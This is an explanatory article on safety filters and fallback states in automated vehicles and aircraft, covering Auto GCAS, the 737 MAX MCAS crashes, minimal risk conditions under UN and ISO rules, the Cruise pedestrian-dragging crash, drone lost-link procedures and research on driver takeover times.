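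The designers required the collision avoidance system, in order of precedence, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do that. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt an avoidance manoeuvre and choose smaller safety margins for low flying.

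Researchers in a 1995 study investigated how late the system should act by asking pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

The best-known Auto GCAS rescue took place over Arizona on 5 May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor, in another aircraft, called "recover" three times, but neither could help while the student was unconscious. At about the time of the third call, the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student told Thuloweit of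 waking to the instructor's voice and starting to pull up, but the system had already acted by then. At the average rate of the fall, the aircraft would have dropped 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

Published counts of such rescues differ, largely because they date from different years. In August 2016, a squadron commander quoted by Thuloweit put the total at four pilots. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s*, a sponsored article published by Defense One in August 2020, gives nine aircraft and 10 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an article written between July 2020 and the summer of 2022. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated and presumably later page, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, a page with news up to April 2026, gives the highest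 count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

Before Auto GCAS entered service, Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. The number of pilots saved is already higher. But these figures come from the air force and the manufacturer, and counting a rescue means judging what would otherwise have happened, since pilots sometimes wake in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16V, not yet fitted with Auto GCAS, which fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet in December 2025 after its pilot passed out. The pilot came round after repeated calls from a wingman and flew home. Even if a few of the 12 aircraft would have survived anyway, the record is impressive for a system that makes one manoeuvre.

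Taiwan aims to have the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) in all its upgraded F-16s by the end of 2027. Israel also plans to install it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

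### A wet road

A proof that a filter works applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose rain has reduced a car's maximum deceleration from 6 to 4 m/s², but the filter still uses 6. At 20 m/s the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it cannot stop before an obstacle 40 metres ahead, although the filter calculates that it can do so with 6.7 metres to spare.

How hard the car hits the obstacle depends on the design. With Simplex, it brakes as hard as it can from the start and hits at 8.9 m/s. With the closest-action filter, it brakes at 1.9 m/s² for the first half-second and hits at 11 m/s, with about 50% more energy. By interfering as little as possible, this filter uses up margin that might have absorbed some of the error. The barrier function with *γ* = 1 happens to do as well as Simplex because it requires braking of at least 4 m/s² throughout.

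Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a disturbance with a fixed maximum size to the model and requiring the filter's condition to hold in the worst case. For the car, this would mean always assuming braking at 4 m/s², so the filter would require 50 metres of clear road at 20 m/s, even in dry weather, when 33 would be enough. A car that measured the grip of the road could keep the shorter distance on dry days, but its safety would depend on one more sensor.

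### MCAS and the faulty sensor

A filter acts on its measurements of the state, and if these are wrong it can make a safe situation dangerous. This happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high, these engines tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

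The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, but at that speed they could not turn it by hand. They appear to have restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX.

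MCAS was cruder than the filters described above, because it did not calculate whether its correction would leave the aircraft in a recoverable state. A filter that did calculate this could still have made the same mistake with the same data, because pushing the nose down would have been right if the angle of attack really had been 75 degrees.

Auto GCAS has several protections that MCAS lacked. Hobbs and colleagues describe tests of whether components are still sending signals and whether the values are reasonable, partly to prevent a failed navigation unit from making the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. A check for reasonable values would probably have caught the jump to 75 degrees on the Ethiopian aircraft. It might well have missed the Lion Air fault, since a steady error of 21 degrees can produce plausible readings, but comparing the two sensors would have exposed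 it. Pilots also learn about Auto GCAS in training, whereas Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX flight manual.

Boeing's revised software compares the readings from the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is right, so switching the correction off is reasonable when trained pilots are at the controls. But the protection is then lost whenever its data is. After an aircraft without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former Taiwanese F-16 instructor quoted by NOWnews cautioned against blaming the missing system, because it could not have acted if the mission computer that supplies its data had failed. On a driverless van, switching off the filter would leave the unverified driving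 software in sole charge, so the van would do better to slow down and stop while some of its sensors still work.

### Hazards outside the limits

A filter enforces only the limits that people have written into it. Auto GCAS has a map of the ground but no information about other aircraft, so it cannot prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says account for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL has flight-tested a combined system, Auto ICAS, that avoids both ground and mid-air collisions. It was not in service when AFRL wrote about it, because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging positions.

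Each extra limit can also conflict with those already in place. For example, diving to avoid another aircraft is dangerous close to the ground. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that respects every limit, but it is expensive to develop and verify. Separate filters are cheaper, and when they conflict, a simple rule is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Under this rule, an aircraft might enter forbidden airspace while climbing away from a hill. Sometimes no action satisfies every limit, so the minimally invasive filter's optimisation problem has no solution and the system still needs a backup controller.

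In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) study commands that keep a vehicle safe but cause its mission to fail. A delivery van might drive safely past the depot where it should have collected a parcel, or take a detour that leaves too little fuel for the rest of its round. A filter that checks only for collisions and road edges would allow both.

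One proposed monitor predicts the vehicle's next few steps and checks whether, at each step, the vehicle is safe and can still reach its remaining checkpoints and goal without entering a restricted area or running out of fuel. If either check fails, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller slows the vehicle down and keeps it in its lane.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in a driving simulator by corrupting the planner's commands, with 108 runs for each method. With no monitor, the vehicle completed 44% of its missions. A Simplex filter that checked only driving safety also reached 44% and detected none of the mission faults. Their monitor raised the rate to 73%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and cut the share of runs in which the vehicle entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. In a trial with a neural network issuing the commands, the success rate rose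 from 28% to 75% over 36 runs.

The zero for the Simplex filter is unsurprising because Tsai and Hariri chose faults that it was not designed to detect. Checking the mission rules only at the present moment did not help either. That monitor detected faults in 41% of runs and intervened about 30 times per run, yet the vehicle completed only 44% of its missions. By the time the vehicle broke a mission rule, it was usually too late to recover. Checking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, and checking four steps ahead gave 72%, but checking further ahead brought almost no gain.

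Looking ahead also led the monitor to reject between 1% and 11% of feasible commands in runs without faults. The rejection rate varied with how far ahead the monitor looked, but followed no clear pattern. The mission success rates reported alongside are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each rate is based on about six runs.

The fallback controller took over in all 30 of the monitor's failed missions but could not save them. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the remaining weakness is mainly in recovery, though in nine of those runs the monitor also detected the fault late or not at all. The vehicle failed to drive safely in 24 of the 30, often in dense traffic, where slowing down and staying in lane was not enough to keep it safe.

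## What counts as a safe state, and when is there none?

A safe state has to stay safe until somebody resolves the problem, which may take minutes or hours. Whether one exists depends on the surroundings as well as the machine.

### Trains, cars and aircraft

In a fail-safe design, the failure itself puts the system into a state where the hazard is gone. On most trains, for example, air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so the brakes come on if the pipe bursts or a coupling breaks. Stopping removes most of the danger because the signalling keeps other trains out of the occupied stretch of track. A fire in a tunnel is an exception, because stopping there would leave the passengers in the smoke. Railways therefore generally want a burning train to continue to a station or the open air.

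A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, at least until it reaches safety. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has nowhere to stop, so the other engine must get it to an airport that may be hours away.

The usual way to achieve this is to duplicate parts, but that helps less than it seems to. Suppose a flight computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each flight. If two such computers fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a shared software bug, the chance rises to about 1 in a million. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point to the nuclear industry, which learned that adding more identical units does not make failures extremely rare. Its remedy is diversity, such as using emergency diesel generators of different designs.

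A car falls between the train and the airliner because it can stop within seconds but has no signalling to protect it from the traffic behind. A following driver doing 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 124 metres to stop. At 50 km/h the same driver needs 37 metres. A stationary car in a live lane is therefore far more dangerous on a motorway than on a city street. To reach the hard shoulder and stop safely there, the car must be fail-operational, with sensors, steering, brakes and power that keep working for perhaps another half a minute.

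### The minimal risk condition

The standard term for a car's safe state is "minimal risk condition". It comes from J3016, the vocabulary of automated driving published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quoted J3016's definition as a condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. A joint ISO and SAE version narrowed this in 2021 to a "stable, stopped condition", and ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) uses the newer wording.

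Both versions require the condition to reduce the risk of a crash, but neither sets a limit on the remaining risk. A vehicle can therefore reach a minimal risk condition without being safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) draws on work by Stolte and colleagues that distinguishes this condition from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A minimal risk condition is what the vehicle's safety mechanisms achieve in response to a particular event, and its risk may still exceed what people have agreed to accept.

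ISO 23793-1 divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets detailed requirements for the two simplest:

- In a straight stop, the car brakes but does not steer to follow the lane. On a bend, it may leave its lane.
- In an in-lane stop, the car also steers, so that it comes to rest inside its lane.

Stopping on the shoulder usually means crossing at least one lane boundary, so the car must also detect what is beside and behind it. The more severe the failure, the fewer of these manoeuvres the car can still perform, and the remaining ones tend to end in less safe places.

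A minimal risk manoeuvre aims for the safest achievable stop, which need not be the quickest. It may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once it has started, the driving system cannot return to normal operation automatically. A temporary halt within the operational design domain does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a van that waits for a shower to pass may not have performed one.

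If a crash or fault completely disables the driving system, even this is impossible. The standard leaves such cases to a separate vehicle function, called a failure mitigation strategy, that brings the car to a controlled stop on its existing path.

SAE's level 3 of automation requires a person who is ready to take over, while level 4 requires the system to reach a minimal risk condition without help. According to an essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, this distinction disappears if any stop the system can manage counts as a minimal risk condition. Even a system that can only stop in its lane would then qualify as level 4, leaving no systems at level 3.

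The essay proposes two terms instead. The *attainable* condition is the best that the car can reach given all its faults, including those in its driving system. The *expected* condition is the best that a working driving system could reach in the same car on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the attainable condition. But a working driving system would have reached the shoulder, so this one has failed even though it reached the attainable condition.

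The proposal makes it harder for a manufacturer to present a weakness in its own design as bad luck. A car without a backup power supply might have to stop in a live lane when its main supply fails, and under the current wording that stop would count as a success. A drawback, which the essay concedes, is that somebody must decide which parts of the car belong to the driving system. It is not obvious whether a brake actuator does.

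### UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the agreement six months to object, and the regulation becomes binding law only if no more than a fifth of them do. The estimate in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that it would enter into force about a month after adoption was too early.

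The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" where earlier rules had "minimal risk condition". The change seems more accurate, since a car that stops in a lane reduces the risk but doesn't necessarily minimise it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance, according to which the driving requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposal, the vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights flashing. Its examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

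These examples carry very different risks. The regulation requires evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, so a manufacturer must still justify its choice. Two manufacturers could nevertheless justify quite different stops on the same road.

The drafters also disagreed about vehicles with nobody on board to take over. An explanation in the draft guidance implied that features without a fallback user, the person who must respond to a request to drive, could meet a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting this and argued that features with or without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. The working group had not fully explored how the two kinds of fallback should differ, and a later document listed by GlobalAutoRegs recommended leaving out an explanation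 of the difference until the next phase of work.

Another proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), exposes a gap in reporting. As the text stood in April, a manufacturer had to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe location, because the regulation did not define "unsafe location". If this doesn't change, the official figures could count a stop just beyond a blind bend as a success.

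China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a level 3 car whose user does not take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure would make the roadside stop unsafe. The car must turn on its hazard lights and still let the user intervene, and the automated driving feature stays off until somebody restarts the powertrain. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. It gives level 3 cars much of the duty that the Stanford essay assigns only to level 4.

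### Ranking the places to stop

A car with only one safe state has no safe option left if a fault puts that state out of reach. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, therefore argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a car with a damaged sensor and a car with no steering each have a suitable one to aim for. The Stanford essay suggests some possible levels: stopping in place, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a parking lot or at the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The hospital would be a good choice if a passenger had chest pains, but not if the car had a flat tyre.

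According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether such a condition is acceptable by how often vehicles end up in it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. Roughly speaking, these can be multiplied. If a fleet makes *f* such stops a year, each lasts *t* minutes on average, and the chance of being hit is *r* per minute, the expected number of collisions is

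*f* × *r* × *t*

Clearing stopped cars twice as fast therefore helps as much as halving the number of stops.

Once the car has stopped, an operator may be able to move it somewhere better, but the move has a risk of its own. Let *r₁* be the risk per minute in the present position, *r₂* the risk per minute in the better one, and *m* the risk of the move. If help is *t* minutes away, moving is worthwhile when

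*m* + *r₂t* < *r₁t*

Suppose, for illustration, that a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit, that the chance on the shoulder is a tenth of that, and that moving there has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a crash. If help will take half an hour, the risk is about 0.3% for staying in the lane and 0.08% for moving. If help will take three minutes, staying is safer, at 0.03% against 0.053%. Moving becomes safer when the wait is longer than about five and a half minutes.

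Nobody has good values for these numbers, and Kröger and Brettin stress that the risks in their diagrams are only illustrative. They do explain what *m* consists of. The operator's connection may break halfway, leaving the car across two lanes. A faulty car may swerve into the faster lane. Other drivers may already be steering around the car, believing it to be stationary, and be surprised when it moves.

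They also consider cases where the operator must choose between an unacceptable position and an unacceptable manoeuvre. Their remedy is to decide earlier which roads the vehicle may use. If it would have nowhere acceptable to stop on a road, that road should perhaps not be in its operational design domain, even if the vehicle drives along it perfectly well. This would rule out some long bridges and tunnels without a shoulder, at least for vehicles that cannot be relied on to reach the far end after a failure. The rule is strict enough to also exclude a good deal of ordinary motorway where roadworks have closed the shoulder.

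Kröger and Brettin examined five causes of a stop in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts and found that a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as the traffic changes. They found little regulation of what should happen next. EU rules let a vehicle leave the stopped state once its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone, while ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. If the cause remains, the regulations contain no procedure for getting the car off the road.

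### The Cruise crash

The most serious failure of a pull-over manoeuvre on record happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but it ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then set off again to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

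Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise commissioned to investigate, found that the software had wrongly registered the collision as a side impact. The planned response to a side impact was to clear the lane, which is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not track her or detect that she was trapped. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

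Almost any list of minimal risk conditions ranks stopping at the kerb above stopping in the middle of the lane. The Cruise car followed this ranking correctly, with terrible results, because the ranking compared two positions and left out the risk of moving between them. In the terms used above, *m* is normally small at walking pace, but with a person under the car, severe injury is almost certain. The car was already in the best state available when it first stopped.

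In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software to keep them still after a crash of this kind. The fix still depends on the car recognizing the crash. A more cautious rule would keep a car where it is after any impact that might have involved a person, until somebody has looked underneath. More cars would then block lanes after minor collisions, which seems acceptable on city streets, where traffic is slow, but is harder to accept on a motorway.

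### Stops in live traffic

Keeping a car stationary has drawbacks too, and they grow when many cars stop at once. In 2026, a malfunction in the Chinese city of Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis standing in traffic. Cities deal with single breakdowns every day, but a hundred cars stranded at once are a different sort of problem, even if each car has done what its designers intended. Kröger and Brettin, who study privately owned cars, mention that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. An assessment of one car on an otherwise normal road cannot reveal the danger, because it assumes that traffic can flow around the car and that a tow truck can reach it.

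Similar but smaller incidents happened earlier in the United States. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 11 publicly documented entries on automated vehicles that behaved badly around people, seven of which concern vehicles that stopped in the way of others. In Austin, robotaxis pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi there reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal mass shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until responders steered it away by hand. A delivery robot in Hollywood blocked a fire engine.

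The other four entries are about vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still or kept away. One robotaxi drove away from police officers during a stop, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Tandon and colleagues also list the Cruise crash, in which the worst harm came when the car started moving again after stopping. The collection therefore doesn't quite match its title, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that vehicles should stop less.

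The researchers attribute each entry to perception, planning, control or some combination of these. Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five. These counts do not establish which fault is most common on the road, because the sample is small, it comes from news reports and official hearings, and some entries describe a pattern of complaints rather than a single event. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no central system for reporting such incidents.

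They also grant that stopping effectively lowers the immediate risk of a crash, which is a strong argument for it. A car that loses its sensors at 50 km/h travels blind for 14 metres every second until it stops. Once stationary, it cannot run anybody over, and although other vehicles can hit it, in a city they are usually slow enough to stop or steer round it. The published cases of obstruction mostly involve delay. Delaying an ambulance can kill a patient, but none of the 11 summaries establishes that a delay harmed one, and there is no record of the crashes that stopping prevented.

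A car that cannot sense the road should almost certainly stop at once. The case for stopping immediately is weaker if the car can sense the road but cannot work out how to proceed, or if it has lost only one of several sensors, because it may be able to crawl another 200 metres to a side street. Some researchers have proposed restricted operational design domains, in which a damaged vehicle may keep driving at low speed or on a limited set of roads. Many of the robotaxis that stopped in the street during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 were presumably still capable of such limited driving, since the blackout cut power to the traffic lights and did not damage the cars.

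It also helps if people at the scene can move the vehicle. The UK has proposed guidance on the UN rules about instructions from police and other road-safety agents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers could meet the requirement partly through remote intervention, or by letting the officer drive the car away. A stopped car that any police officer can move within a minute is a much smaller hazard than one that needs a call to a distant control room.

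### Lost-link procedures for drones

A drone pilot on the ground depends on a radio link, and if it breaks the drone has to manage alone. Designers prepare for this with a lost-link procedure, which the drone stores before take-off. Details vary, but on a larger drone it typically runs as follows:

1. The drone waits for a set time in case the link returns.
2. It changes its transponder code to 7400, which informs air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost contact.
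3. It flies a planned route to a holding point away from people and circles there while the pilot tries to reconnect.
4. If the link is still down at a set time or fuel level, the drone lands at a planned site. If it cannot land by itself, it may end the flight deliberately over an empty area.

When a drone loses its link, a predictable route matters more than the best possible one. Controllers cannot give the drone instructions, but they can keep other aircraft out of its way if they know where it will go. That would be harder if the drone chose a better route on its own.

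Circling is at best a temporary safe state, because it uses fuel or battery. A circling drone must also keep enough to get home, and how much it needs depends on the wind. Suppose a small drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air and its battery lasts 30 minutes, of which 5 are a reserve. In still air it can fly out for 12.5 minutes and still return in time. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second on the way out, it flies out at 20 metres per second over the ground but returns at only 10, so the journey back takes twice as long and it must turn round after 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If it flies out for 12.5 minutes, then loses its link and turns back, its battery will run out, reserve included, about 4.5 kilometres short of home.

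In that case, the drone would follow the lost-link procedure exactly and still come down in the wrong place. To prevent this, the software must do as the safety filters described earlier do and check throughout the flight that the backup plan can still succeed, turning the drone round before the plan becomes impossible.

The procedure can also fail to start. In August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. A software fault kept it from returning to base, as it was supposed to do when contact was lost, and it flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after roughly half an hour and landed it safely.

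### Emergency autoland

The only good safe state for an aircraft with people on board is stopped on a runway. Until recently, a small aircraft could reach that state only if somebody on board could fly. In 2020, the avionics manufacturer Garmin introduced Autoland, a system that can land the aircraft by itself. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. It chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, fuel, weather and runway length. It then announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who has recovered can switch it off.

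Autoland is a fairly pure example of fail-operational design, because the flight has to continue after its most important component, the pilot, has failed. It still needs a working autopilot, working flight controls and a suitable runway within range.

Garmin confirmed that Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland took control and landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Early reports of an incapacitated pilot were based on the system's automated radio message. According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks, were conscious and decided to leave the system engaged.

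The landing therefore showed that Autoland works in a real emergency, but it probably did not save people who would otherwise have died. The pilots' decision was still sensible. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness, and people affected by it often feel well, so a crew in that situation has good reason to doubt its own confidence.

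## How quickly and how well can a person take over?

The pilots of the King Air left the landing to Autoland. More often, a system calls on a person because its designers expect the person to do better. This works only if the person responds correctly and in time, and a fast response can easily be wrong.

### The time budget

Every step of a handover takes time. The software has to detect the problem and alert the person, who then has to take in the situation (orientation), decide what to do, and do it. To prevent harm, all of this must fit into the time before the harm happens:

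detection + alert + orientation + decision + action < time until harm

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, about 36 metres per second, when its sensors register a stationary lorry 250 metres ahead. At that speed, the car would reach the lorry in 6.9 seconds. The software takes half a second to recognise the lorry and sound an alarm, during which the car travels 18 metres. The driver, who was reading, starts to brake 2.7 seconds later, after another 98 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 109 metres more, so the car stops 25 metres short of the lorry. A driver who needed 4 seconds to start braking would hit it at 57 km/h.

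Late detection can leave the driver no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering systems. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left its lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, which is hardly enough time for even an attentive driver to respond.

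### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, while the driver may do something else. It calls the request to take over a "transition demand". In the version that took effect in January 2023, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The system alerts the driver with a visual signal and a sound, a vibration or both. It also suspends films and other distractions on the car's built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it.
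2. After 4 seconds at the latest, it must intensify the warning and add a vibration if there was none.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand began.
4. It brings the car to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, with the hazard lights on, and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

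The 10 seconds are therefore a minimum wait before the car begins to stop, and the paragraph sets no maximum. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 163 metres, so if the system waits 10 seconds for an unresponsive driver before braking, the car travels more than half a kilometre after the takeover demand. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

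Unexpected roadworks allow no such planning. If the sensors detect them 300 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h would reach them in 8.3 seconds, before the minimum 10-second wait for the driver to take over has ended. The regulation therefore leaves the system responsible for avoiding the collision. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate, and it must brake hard when a collision is imminent, whether or not the driver has responded.

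The system must also monitor whether the driver could respond at all. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand. If a driver passes out just after giving the required signs, and the system uses the full 30 and 15 seconds, the car could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop.

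When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the system checks that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or is at least facing the driving task. The check is sensible, but it cannot show whether the driver understands the reason for the demand.

### Measured takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

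The standard deviation measures how much the averages differ from one another, so individual drivers vary even more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, acknowledge that some participants may have taken much longer than their group's average, and point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A system designed for the average driver therefore leaves out most of the drivers who are likely to crash.

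People also take over faster when the situation is more urgent. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. In the experiment with the longest average, participants had a 60-second countdown and apparently saw no reason to hurry. The figures thus reflect motivation as well as ability, and a short average does not show that drivers would have been comfortable with so little time.

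Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend its own screens, but it does not cover a phone in the driver's hand. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though only a few studies tested this.

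Almost all of the 129 studies used a driving simulator, and five used a real car. Participants in a simulator know that they are in an experiment and that nothing can hit them. This could make them slower than drivers in real danger, or faster than drivers who are not expecting a request to take over.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a more recent review, examined 100 articles on takeover time and on how much time systems should allow. Experimenters have commonly given distracted drivers 7 seconds, but the review cites evidence that drivers understand the situation poorly with so little time. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that reported both figures, the recommended time exceeded the average takeover time by 6 seconds, mainly so that the driver could complete the manoeuvre without panic.

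Too much time can also be a problem, because a driver who receives a request long before anything appears on the road may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time from signals such as gaze and hand position, then adding a buffer. That seems better than a fixed time, but it depends on the car detecting the problem early enough to choose when to alert the driver.

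### Control without understanding

A driver can retake the controls long before understanding the situation. Some studies measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure it until the first deliberate input, typically a steering wheel turn of more than two degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%. Even a deliberate input can be wrong, such as swerving into an occupied lane. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situational awareness had faster first reactions, such as turning their eyes to the road. But awareness added little to explaining their takeover times, so a quick takeover is weak evidence that the driver understands the situation.

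Danger can keep increasing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. The time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point an average of 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

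This does not show that the handovers made things worse. The gap was already closing and would probably have kept shrinking briefly whoever was in control, and nobody knows what the system would have done if it had stayed on. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, they had begun to act before the system switched off. A driver surprised by a request would probably need longer to bring the gap under control.

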